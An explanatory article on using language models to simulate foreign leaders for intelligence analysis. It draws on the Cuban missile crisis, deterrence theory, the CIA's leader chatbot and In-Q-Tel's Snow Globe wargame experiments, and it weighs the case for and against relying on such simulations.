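# AI Simulations of Foreign Leaders and Crisis Stability

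## Foreign leaders, crises and the problem of reading intentions

A leader simulation is a language model set up to answer questions or make choices as a specific foreign leader would. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers. The New York Times reported in *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) that the agency developed it over about two years to help profile foreign leaders.

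Governments want such profiles because they need to know what other governments intend, and intentions are harder to learn than most facts. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA board that drafted national intelligence estimates, explained why in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He distinguished things that somebody knows but the analyst does not, such as the number of Soviet bombers, from things that nobody knows because nobody has decided them yet. Leaders themselves have not yet decided much of what they will do in next year's crisis. To illustrate how plans change, Kent suggested asking almost anyone about next year's holiday, writing down the answer, and asking again a year later.

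Kent thought this was less of an obstacle in ordinary times than it sounds. A statesman must persuade his advisers and respect traditions and national interests, and diplomats keep him informed. These pressures usually leave so few options that a competent analyst can forecast his choice without knowing much about him. Some of them weaken in an international crisis, a confrontation in which time is short and war is a real possibility. Decisions move up to a president or premier and a small circle around him. Introducing the transcripts in *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight 1987), McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that advisers in the Cuban missile crisis could clarify the possibilities but that the decisions "must be those of one man".

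### What each side had to guess in 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, whose revolutionary government the United States had tried to overthrow at the Bay of Pigs a year earlier. American aircraft photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and on 28 October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to dismantle the missiles. Kennedy estimated the odds of nuclear war at "between one out of three and even", according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

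American intelligence misjudged Khrushchev a month before photographs revealed Soviet missiles in Cuba. In the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), an estimate dated 19 September, analysts read the Soviet arms deliveries as an effort to protect Fidel Castro's regime. They judged that Moscow could see the danger of putting an offensive base there. They wrote that medium-range missiles would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean a far greater willingness to run risks than the Soviet Union had shown. The analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they relied on past Soviet behaviour, which had been cautious. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, later explained that they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". John McCone, the CIA's director, had said in August that he suspected missiles, but Kent disagreed.

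*The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), also published in the CIA's journal, is harsher. It describes the analysts' imagined Soviet decision maker as "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. Nobody had tested the assumption that Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro. This is mirror imaging, intelligence officers' term for the error of assuming that an adversary reasons as they do. Kent knew the danger well. His first rule of estimating was to see the world through the other man's eyes, and he admitted that his pulse quickened when critics offered him this as a new idea. His analysts tried to reason like the Soviet leadership, but the leadership they imagined was more prudent than the real one.

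Khrushchev had to guess whether Kennedy would tolerate the missiles, and the evidence on what he believed is mixed. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled in his memoir *Breaking with Moscow*, extracted in Time, that Khrushchev said in late 1961 that Kennedy lacked "a strong backbone". The historian Serhii Plokhy concludes, according to Library Journal's review of *Nuclear Folly*, that Khrushchev thought he could bully the young president. Smith, following the historian John Lewis Gaddis, holds instead that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and feared that it would invade Cuba. Khrushchev could have thought Kennedy weak and the United States dangerous, but the two accounts would have led an analyst to different forecasts. An analyst who thought him contemptuous might have expected him to push until somebody stopped him, while one who thought him frightened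 might have expected him to settle for a promise to leave Cuba alone.

In *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, dated 22 October, Kennedy (1962) wrote that his greatest concern had been that the Soviet government "would not correctly understand the will and determination of the United States".

The guessing was most intense on 27 October. The day before, Khrushchev had sent a private letter offering, in vague terms, to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Now Moscow broadcast another letter, which also required the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell which letter was the real offer, or whether the same person was behind both. Bundy suspected that somebody in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev. Llewellyn Thompson, until recently the ambassador there, believed that Khrushchev had written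 the private letter himself and sent it without clearing it with his colleagues. Kennedy thought the public demand settled the matter, because Khrushchev could hardly retreat from it in front of the world. Thompson disagreed, telling the president that the important thing for Khrushchev was to be able to say "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion". Kennedy agreed to answer the private letter, though the transcripts that Bundy and Blight published suggest he was never quite convinced.

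Soviet records largely bear Thompson out. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), Khrushchev had proposed much the same bargain to his colleagues on 25 October. Five days later he told visiting Czechoslovak communists that "our main aim was to save Cuba", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). Thompson had the advantage of knowing Khrushchev. *The Kremlinologist* (Thompson and Thompson, 2018), written by Thompson's daughters, recounts that Secretary of State Dean Rusk called Thompson "our Russian in the Room".

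There are two reasons to discount the success somewhat. On the evening of 27 October Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey as well, so the crisis did not test whether the no-invasion pledge would have been enough by itself. Khrushchev also had reason to say he had achieved his aims, because he was explaining a retreat to allies.

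Thompson may also have been wrong about why the missiles were in Cuba. At their farewell meeting in Moscow, while the missiles and 40,000 Soviet troops were on their way, Khrushchev told him at least five times that he would sign a German peace treaty and so end Western access to Berlin. This led Thompson to think that Berlin was the main motive. According to a contributor to ISSF, a forum for scholarship on international security, Kennedy and the CIA took a similar view, which raised the stakes for them. Kennedy expected a more dangerous crisis over Berlin in November if he left the missiles in place. But Khrushchev told the Czechoslovaks that he had talked about Berlin to draw attention away from Cuba. Thompson had known Khrushchev for years and had a good sense of what he would accept, but Khrushchev may still have misled him about Berlin.

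Some of the danger in the Cuban Missile Crisis was outside either leader's direct control. When American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, its captain wondered whether "war has already started up above", and the officer in charge of its nuclear torpedo ordered preparations to fire it. The crew did not fire. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes both men. An accurate reading of Khrushchev's intentions would have given no warning of this episode.

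### Deterrence and crisis stability

Strategists already had terms for such dangers, and most of them concern beliefs. Deterrence means preventing an act by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained. The political scientist Robert Jervis stressed that deterrence depends on the losses the other side perceives. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), he argued that it can fail if the two sides disagree about how much a punishment would hurt or how likely the threatener is to inflict it. His example of the first kind of disagreement is Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale hero who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, which is where he wants to go.

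Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis has a strong incentive to strike first or escalate. The idea owes most to Thomas Schelling, an economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the 1950s. He began with the example of a householder who comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, and each has a reason to shoot because he can see that the other is afraid.

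Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players who understand the danger of reciprocal fear could still fall victim to it through a "multiplier" effect. In the suspected mechanism, State A sees a small chance that State B will attack, which gives A a slight reason to attack first. B can work this out, so B has more reason to fear A. A must then allow for B's added fear. Both states' estimates of the chance of attack can rise this way even if neither wants a war. Whether they rise enough to cause an attack depends on how much a state gains by going first.

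Two states can deter each other well and still be unstable in a crisis. Suppose each prefers peace to any war, including one it starts, but would much rather strike first than second, because a first strike would destroy many of the enemy's weapons on the ground. While both expect peace, neither attacks. But if one comes to think war is likely anyway, its choice is between striking first and striking second, and it has a strong reason to strike first. To reduce this danger, Schelling and his colleagues favoured protecting retaliatory weapons, in buried silos and on submarines, so that striking first would gain little.

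Khrushchev made much the same argument to the Czechoslovaks when he explained why he had rejected a letter from Castro. He said the letter urged the Soviet Union to start a nuclear war, though Castro had in fact proposed a nuclear strike only if the United States invaded Cuba. A first strike could not knock out the opponent, Khrushchev said, because missiles underground and at sea would survive to answer it. Yet he was still unsure what Kennedy would do. According to the minutes held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he also said he could not rule out an American attack on Cuba within a day.

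### Escalation, signals and misperception

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity or scope. In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn described it as a ladder of 44 rungs, from diplomatic protest to strategic nuclear war, with thresholds at which the parties might stop. On 27 October 1962 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, described several such steps to his colleagues. Because the Cubans and Soviets were now firing on American reconnaissance aircraft, he said, a limited strike on the missile sites would no longer be enough, and the United States would also have to hit air defences and airfields. He argued that an attack on that scale would require readiness to invade within days, and that the Soviets would then probably feel forced to respond somewhere, perhaps against the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. When Robert Kennedy asked what would happen if the Soviets did attack, McNamara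 replied that he was not prepared to answer.

Leaders try to stop such an escalation by telling each other what they will and will not do, and the listener has to decide whether to believe it. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, stated that there were no Soviet atomic missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev told the Czechoslovaks approvingly, "And he was lying. And how!" A costly signal is a statement or act that is believable because a bluffer would be unwilling to make it. Stopping ships at sea qualifies because it risks a fight. A public demand may also qualify, since a leader who drops it loses face, and this is why Kennedy took the demand about Turkey so seriously. Thompson, who had read the same letter, thought the demand might be mere pressure. He and Kennedy differed over how much Khrushchev would mind backing down.

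Misperception is a wrong belief about the other side's intentions, capabilities or view of oneself, and it can arise without deceit. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulates this in a game where language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. An accident occasionally replaces a player's chosen move with a harsher one, and the opponent sees the move without learning that it was an accident. Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) traces several routes from misperception to war, including military overconfidence, failed coercion, failed appeasement and pre-emptive strikes.

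The direction of the error matters a great deal for policy. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two models of how wars begin. In the spiral model, each state exaggerates the other's hostility. One arms for its own safety, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in reply, and each build-up prompts another. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* uses "spiral" for any conflict that grows through this kind of feedback. In the deterrence model, one state intends to take something and underestimates the willingness of others to fight. Jervis associated the spiral with the First World War and the failure to deter an aggressor with the Second.

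According to a course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, concessions will often work where threats would make matters worse, and vice versa. Concessions can calm a frightened government but encourage a greedy one, while threats can restrain a greedy government but alarm a frightened one. A leader choosing between them therefore has to judge the other leader's motives, but visible conduct may be consistent with either fear or greed. Khrushchev may have sent missiles to Cuba because he feared an invasion, in which case the crisis looks like a spiral, or because he thought Kennedy would give way, in which case it looks like a failure of deterrence.

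### Why a fluent imitation may be a poor forecast

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Engineers build one by running it over an enormous quantity of writing and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Because the writing includes speeches, interviews, memoirs and news reports, the model learns how particular people talk as well as how people talk in general. If a user tells it to answer as a certain president, the likeliest next words become ones that this president might use, including the president's pet phrases, grievances and official positions. The model can also answer questions that nobody ever asked the president, because it composes new text and does not have to look up an old answer.

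A model can sound like a leader without being able to forecast the leader's decisions. Leaders choose most of their recorded words for an audience, and they sometimes lie. A good imitation of Gromyko in October 1962 would have denied that the missiles existed. Private deliberations seldom reach outsiders until years later. Grave crises are also rare, so a model has few examples of how any one leader behaves in them. It may rely instead on the leader's ordinary conduct, as U.S. intelligence analysts in September 1962 relied on the Soviet Union's record of caution.

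Kent had seen people run into the same difficulty. He wrote that one intelligence service set up a mock Kremlin staff that included some former Communists. The staff was soon giving Soviet problems "impeccable Marxist solutions", to which a Stalin or a Khrushchev "would not have given the time of day". Its members had mastered how Communists argued, but this told them little about the few men in charge.

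Imitation may still be useful for forecasting. Thompson's best contribution on 27 October was a line he imagined Khrushchev saying, and it served Kennedy well. But Thompson could draw on years of private conversation with Khrushchev. Only tests against real decisions can show how far a very large amount of text can make up for a language model's lack of such experience.

The first question about simulations of foreign leaders is whether analysts who consult them predict a leader's choices better than analysts who don't. The second is how relying on them affects a crisis. Officials who trust a simulated adversary may read the real adversary's signals differently, and the adversary may learn of this. Even a simulation that is right more often than human analysts could make war more likely if officials trusted it when the leader departed from past behavior.

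## How a language model is made to play a specific leader

The CIA's chatbot became publicly known in January 2025. According to The New York Times, CIA analysts already combed through spies' reports and public information to write profiles that predict how leaders will behave, and the chatbot now helps them. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer at the time, called it "a fantastic example" of software that the agency had put into use quickly and cheaply. His job was to make it easier for private companies to sell technology to the CIA, which may be why he talked about speed and cost. The newspaper did not quote him on how well the virtual leaders predict the real ones.

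Nover noted in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA had not disclosed what technology the chatbot uses, whether contractors worked on it, or how it secures conversations that are probably classified. The Times did not name any of the simulated leaders.

Retellings soon added detail to the Times report. Depond, in *With AI, the CIA creates doubles of foreign leaders*, cited the Times but wrote that the "digital doubles" draw on public data and intelligence collected by the agency. The Times had said this only of the analysts' profiles. In April 2026 the Azerbaijani news site Modern.az reported in *Putin's "twin" created* that the CIA was working on "digital twins" of world leaders such as Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. The item is a few lines long and names no official, document or other source. It is probably the 2025 story with two names added, and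 it is not good evidence of a new programme.

In the loose sense, a "digital twin" is a simulation of one real person built from data about that person, and the CIA's chatbot may well qualify. Svitlana Volkova, chief of AI at the company Aptima, gave Military.com a stricter definition in *Cognitive Warfare and the Modeling of Human Behavior*: a replica that "exchanges data with the physical copy of the human". No intelligence service could build that kind of twin of a foreign leader, because the leader would have to share data with it. A CIA simulation of Putin could at best take in his latest speeches and whatever spies and satellites pick up.

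The CIA's own statements in 2026 concern more ordinary software. On 9 April its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment), edit them and check drafts against the agency's standards. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) does not mention simulated leaders in its account of the speech. The agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Ellis expected the coworkers to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). That summer the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology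 (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026).

### Building a simulated leader

The CIA has not published the method behind its chatbot, so the best public guide is Snow Globe, a system for playing wargames, exercises in which players make decisions in an imagined crisis. It was built by In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit venture fund that the CIA helped found. Hogan and Brennen (2024) described the design in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* and released the code. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, published in the CIA's journal, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) reported on In-Q-Tel's work with the agency's Directorate of Digital Innovation, including experiments with personas of historical foreign leaders. They did not say whether the chatbot works the same way.

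**Choosing sources.** A builder first decides what to tell the model about the leader. The Snow Globe team based its historical leaders on public information, from sites such as Wikipedia, about each leader's political leanings, leadership style and decision-making preferences. Encyclopedia articles are quick to use, but their writers know how the leader's career turned out and mostly describe settled habits. Speeches give the leader's own words, but a builder who relies on them assumes that the leader believes roughly what he says in public.

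An intelligence service could add its own secret profiles, but the simulation would then reproduce the service's mistakes. If the CIA had built a simulated Khrushchev from its September 1962 estimate, the simulation would have been as cautious as the analysts believed Khrushchev to be. Analysts who consulted it might easily have taken its answers as confirmation of the estimate they were based on.

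The persona prompt is a written description that tells the model whom to play. In the Snow Globe software, it can be a single sentence. Each time a player has to act, the software sends the model the record of the game so far, the persona, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?", and the model writes a plan. Anything about the character that isn't in that text comes from the model's general training.

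This used to be slow work. In the 1980s the RAND Corporation built an automated wargame with programmed players, and a progress report predicted that turning prose descriptions into fewer than half a dozen models of escalation would take most of 1984. Snow Globe accepts prose descriptions directly. But someone still has to choose which traits to include, and when a leader's motives are disputed, as Khrushchev's still are, that choice largely determines the simulation's result.

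**Retrieving documents.** A leader's speeches, letters and interviews may not all fit in a prompt, so many systems retrieve only the relevant passages. The software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and pastes them into the prompt. The model can then cite the leader's position on a subject such as a border treaty without having to reconstruct it from memory. Brennan and colleagues were exploring retrieval to improve their personas.

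The method assumes that what a leader said about a similar subject is a guide to what he will do now. A builder also cannot simply keep adding documents. A War on the Rocks article on wargaming warns that AI players make things up, particularly with long contexts, and present the result with high confidence.

Engineers can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller collection of text, such as everything a leader has published. Unlike a prompt, this changes the model's internal numbers. Hogan and Brennen did not fine-tune their model for any game. Engineers who fine-tune on speeches assume that there are enough of them and that the words are the leader's own, although speechwriters write many speeches. If a leader changes his mind about an ally, an analyst can rewrite a prompt in minutes but has to train a fine-tuned model again.

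Volkova doubts that any of this is enough. "LLMs are not sufficient to model human behavior," she told Military.com. She favours systems that combine a large language model with memory, interacting software agents and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Some of that work simulates whole populations, using posts from Telegram, VK and X to make the agents more like the people they represent. She also said that checking such simulations against reality is "totally understudied", particularly for populations.

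**Adding advisers and institutions.** A leader simulation can consist of one character or a whole government. Snow Globe offers a "team", in which each member gives a response and a designated leader combines them into one. This suits a cabinet that works by compromise better than a dictator who may ignore his advisers. It also leaves out arguments like the one in 1962, when Thompson got his way by contradicting Kennedy to his face, because each adviser submits only one answer. Builders can also leave out the leader's personality. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame whose prompt gave weights to Russian institutions but contained no profile of Putin's personal style.

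Someone then has to write the scenario, which describes the crisis and what the leader knows about it. Snow Globe can give each player a separate and incomplete record of events, which is important for studying misperception. A simulated Khrushchev on 20 October 1962, for example, must not know that American aircraft have photographed the missile sites. Builders can easily get this wrong because they write the scenario from their own side's information. In-Q-Tel connected Snow Globe to a research dataset of 496 historical crises to provide ready-made scenarios. In a plain chatbot, the analyst's questions supply the scenario, and a question such as "What would make you back down?" assumes that the leader would back down.

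In a game with several moves, the model also acts as moderator, a role called the "control" in Snow Globe. It receives the players' plans and an instruction to combine them into a story of the coming month. Hogan and Brennen found that adding "Include unexpected consequences" improved the stories. In one published example, several leaders of a breakaway province suddenly defect to the government they had rebelled against, which nobody had planned. After a few moves, a simulated leader is reacting largely to events the model generated, so a strange decision may come from a bad story rather than a bad persona.

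Snow Globe chooses its words partly at random, so no two runs are identical. Hogan and Brennen think this is right for open-ended games, because the outcome of a real crisis depends on many small details that no scenario contains, and they look at the range of outcomes over repeated runs. Repeated runs are practical because a tabletop exercise that takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more took less than one minute on a consumer graphics card. But an analyst who reads the spread of answers as the leader's own indecision is assuming that the software's randomness resembles the leader's uncertainty.

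### What Snow Globe's tests showed

Hogan and Brennen tested whether personas make a difference by simulating a crisis between two invented nuclear powers, Azuristan and Crimsonia. An Azuristani province with a mostly Crimsonian population declares independence and asks Crimsonia for help. Each country's leader was either a "dove", whose prompt set the goal of avoiding war at all costs, or a "hawk", whose prompt put a national goal first "even if it requires starting a war". The researchers ran each combination 20 times, and each move covered a year.

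| Leader of Azuristan | Leader of Crimsonia | Runs ending in armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

They advised against relying heavily on the raw probabilities, but concluded that the simulation can show a link between personality and outcome. This mattered to them because *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an earlier wargame study, had found that language models did not adequately account for players' backgrounds. The results may differ because the earlier game made the model choose between prewritten options 21 times, whereas Snow Globe lets it write its own plan.

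The result is weaker evidence about real leaders than it looks. The hawks' prompts mentioned starting a war, and the hawks fought more wars, so the experiment mainly shows that the model followed its instructions. A description of a real president seldom includes such an instruction. It may mention that he is proud, distrusts his generals and grew up during a siege, and the model has to infer what he would do about a breakaway province. A test of two invented leaders with one-sentence goals cannot show whether the model does this well.

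The experiments with historical leaders come closer, but Brennan and colleagues say little about them. They found across several experiments that including personas can significantly change the course of a game, though a crude caricature of a leader would also do that. They do not name the leaders or compare the simulated decisions with the ones those leaders made.

Some of the team's other findings suggest that different personas can end up behaving alike. In a trial before the main game, the team surveyed participants and gave each one a "personalized" AI assistant. To the team's surprise, the assistants behaved very similarly. The team suspected that its questionnaire and the way it had built the personas were partly responsible, and it also doubted that people could know what they wanted from a tool they had never used. These were assistants, not simulated leaders, but both rely on a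 written description to make one model behave in noticeably different ways. If much of the description has no effect, a simulated Putin and a simulated Xi might differ mainly in vocabulary.

The model itself can also bias every character towards the same behaviour. In testing, Mistral 7B, a small model, often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when that did not fit the persona. GPT-3.5, a larger model from OpenAI, did so less, and the team found that larger models often captured a persona's nuances better. Both models are now several years old, so these results are weak evidence of how much current models lean this way. The trade-off still matters for intelligence work. A small model can run on an ordinary gaming laptop, which Hogan and Brennen consider crucial where information cannot leave the building, but an analyst who chose one for secrecy might have got simulated adversaries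 who were too willing to negotiate.

The best-known test of Snow Globe with people took place in April 2025 at In-Q-Tel, where six players worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis between countries with invented names. This time the system ran on GPT-4o, a much larger model. Each player worked with AI assistants chosen from a set of six characters: a pacifist, an aggressor, a tactician, a strategist, one focused on details and one focused on the big picture. The characters behaved differently. For example, when asked about Ukraine, the tactician covered the long term but steered the player toward the country's immediate role.

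The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and everyone who answered the survey agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said it had helped them or their team reach their goals, and three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they had not thought of. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. Only one player, who had much more experience of writing prompts, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. The others could judge accuracy by little more than whether the answers sounded right, and in a fictional world there was often no correct answer to compare them with.

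The AI characters in the April game were the players' helpers, so none of this measures how well a language model plays a foreign leader. Brennan and colleagues were studying how officers and AI work together, and they consider the model's tendency to invent things useful in a wargame because it lets the model fill in a fictional world. In a simulation of a real head of government, the same tendency could produce a grievance or threat the leader never had in mind, in a voice the analyst recognises as the leader's.

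### Chinese and Russian counterparts

The closest known Chinese project imitates military commanders, not foreign heads of government. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, in the South China Morning Post, describes a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University in Shijiazhuang. It imitates a human commander's experience, patterns of thought, personality and even flaws, and it has supreme command in large computer wargames involving all branches of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. A team under the engineer Jia Chenxing described it in a Chinese journal. The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* reports that the team wanted it to test plans for conflicts in areas such as Taiwan and the South China Sea, where the existing simulation system gave poor results. Because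 the system replaces the human commander in a wargame, Chinese officers can learn more from it about their own plans than about what a foreign president would do.

The PLA uses the virtual commander only in the laboratory. Chen explains that only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the armed forces. Chinese military writers generally agree that humans should keep command, according to War on the Rocks, which cites a 2025 article arguing that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

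The details of the virtual commander deserve some caution because an earlier story in the same newspaper misreported its source. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA laboratory had connected its military AI to commercial chatbots, and shares in Baidu, which makes one of them, fell 11.5 per cent in a day. The newsletter Pekingnology checked the story against the Chinese paper behind it, and its article *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* concluded that no such military AI existed. The researchers had proposed a design and then typed three prompts into commercial chatbots. Their paper seems to have appeared in the same journal as Jia's work, although the two accounts translate the journal's name slightly differently. The virtual commander may still be real, but a newspaper summary of a paper in this journal is weak evidence of what a system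 can do.

Those three prompts were a crude attempt at simulating an adversary. The researchers gave Baidu's chatbot a list of American and Libyan forces and asked how the Americans would carry out an attack, and then how Libya would respond. The newspaper wrote that the models had predicted the next American move. The aircraft and carriers on the list match those in the 1986 American air raid on Libya, so the chatbot may have been repeating the many published accounts of it.

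There is better evidence that Chinese military researchers can adapt language models to their own purposes. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes their work with Llama, a model that the American company Meta released for others to modify. A team with those skills could also train a model on a foreign leader's speeches, though this doesn't show that anyone has.

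Russia's documented uses of language models are in influence operations. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to create a credible-looking research institute, with papers and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it. The operation's posts reached few people. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) also covers Russian and Chinese use of AI to manipulate information. Such operations need persuasive text but not a forecast of what a particular leader will decide, so they are poor evidence either way about whether Russian services simulate foreign leaders.

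## Three views on whether leader simulations help or harm

Outsiders cannot check how well the CIA's virtual leaders perform, so the public argument about them draws on the related subjects of human leadership analysis, wargames and AI in nuclear decisions. Few of the people cited below were writing only about leader simulations, and some agree with parts of two views.

### The case for using them

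People with the kind of knowledge Llewellyn Thompson gave Kennedy are still scarce. Judd Devermont, a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage* that it takes skill and deep knowledge of a country to write a CIA "visit piece", the short profile a US president reads before meeting a foreign leader. The agency has had fewer analysts and less reporting on sub-Saharan Africa than on other regions. Devermont suggests that AI could profile the rest of a delegation while analysts concentrate on the leader. The CIA's 1983 piece on Cape Verde's president, for example, left out his foreign minister, whom Ronald Reagan turned out to dislike.

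A simulation is also available at any hour and can repeat a conversation. An analyst can ask a simulated leader about a blockade, ask again with a private concession attached, and compare the answers over many more runs than a retired ambassador would agree to. Leo Keay uses language models in roughly this way to study American nuclear strategy, though without imitating a named leader. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Keay describes giving a model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, having it weigh escalation against restraint, and running the exercise hundreds of times. "The goal is not prediction," Keay writes. Nuclear theory rests on a handful of crises, and Keay thinks that refusing to use AI as an analytic tool would also be a risk, because strategists would keep relying on that narrow evidence. Peters (2026), in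 *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, likewise wants the US Department of War to use language models to understand escalation pathways, while people keep control of launch decisions.

Five hundred runs of a model don't provide the evidence that five hundred real crises would, because if the model has the leader wrong, every run shares the mistake. Enthusiasts tend to overlook this limit.

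Advocates also point to the amount a machine can read. William Burns, who directed the CIA until January 2025, told The New York Times that AI models had helped analysts "digest the avalanche of open-source information", and that newer tools helped with secret material too. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint report by an American think tank and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) call for giving such systems "mental model data" on the beliefs, biases, emotional responses and reasoning patterns of important decision makers, especially from sources in several languages. They imagine a family of models, some mining the open internet for a whole region and others using top secret data on specific individuals, with an analyst comparing the results. They concede that understanding how a leader thinks is hard even with very good classified information,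 but give no evidence for their claim that "digital twins could get us very close".

The most interesting claim is that simulations could counter mirror imaging. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider generative AI less prone than people to such cognitive biases. This would matter because, as *Inside the minds of power* (2025) by the Australian think tank ASPI explains, a decision that looks irrational from outside may make complete sense given what the leader believes. Many analysts thought Vladimir Putin unlikely to invade Ukraine in 2022 because they judged that an invasion would be a blunder. A simulated Putin, instructed to reason from grievance, historical destiny and Western encirclement, might have argued for war more forcefully than an analyst in Washington could.

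But a builder who thought the invasion was a blunder might well have described a more calculating man. The model's general training doesn't fully solve this problem, since much of its training text about Putin comes from the same Western commentators. A simulation can correct for mirror imaging only to the extent that its material comes from the leader's side rather than from the people trying to understand him.

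Advocates can fall back on a more modest claim that is harder to refute. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that in the early stages, models need not be accurate as long as they provoke the analyst to think. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA technology chief who praised the chatbot, took a similar view of generative AI when he compared it to a "crazy, drunk friend" in an interview with Bajak (2024), *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*. One can get ideas from such a friend without believing everything he says. ASPI adds that officials already profile foreign leaders informally, under pressure and on intuition, so it is fairer to compare simulations with those hurried judgments than with a perfect assessment.

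This is a reasonable but limited defence of a brainstorming aid. A simulated president used this way does the same job as a colleague who agrees to argue the other side, but more cheaply. The defence cannot justify treating the simulation's answer as evidence of what the real president will do.

### Why sceptics expect distortion

Devermont sees uses for AI, but his account of good leadership analysis is a strong argument against relying on simulations. He calls personality the most important part of a visit piece and the hardest to get right: "not what they have done, but who they are". Analysts often work it out by comparing what a government says with what it does. In 1973, for example, the CIA noticed that Ethiopia's budget suggested less worry about Somalia than Ethiopian officials professed. A model trained on those officials' statements would have reproduced the worry. A builder could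 add the budget to the prompt, but an analyst would already have done the difficult work of noticing the discrepancy.

Closed governments make this worse by leaving little to learn from. Balakrishnan and colleagues, though enthusiastic, say the two main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events are the decisions of individuals and scarce, inconsistent data. They contrast this with weather forecasting, where even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that forecasters understand well. A leader's decision to go to war may have no such ordinary version. It may also be impulsive or opportunistic, and deceptive people are hard to capture in training data. Logan (2024), in *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, warns that language models would worsen the scarcity of information inherent in intelligence analysis.

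When evidence about a leader is scarce, a chatbot could make the problem worse by hiding it. A written profile can leave a question open, and a careful reader will notice the gap. A chatbot sounds equally confident whether it has forty speeches on the subject to draw on or none.

When a language model lacks information about a particular leader, it is likely to simulate a generic statesman. It produces probable text, and a visiting president will most probably say what most visiting presidents say. Before Kenya's president, William Ruto, met President Joe Biden in May 2024, Devermont asked the leading chatbots what Ruto might raise. ChatGPT said Ruto hoped for "a new era of dynamic partnerships", a phrase that would suit almost any guest at the White House. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, mentioned a free trade agreement under negotiation, but no such negotiation existed. The two countries had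 opened trade talks in 2020, so Claude's information may have been several years out of date. Devermont was asking about Ruto, not talking to a simulated Ruto, and models have improved greatly since. A better model will avoid the outdated fact, but whether it also avoids the generic phrase depends on how much it knows about Ruto in particular.

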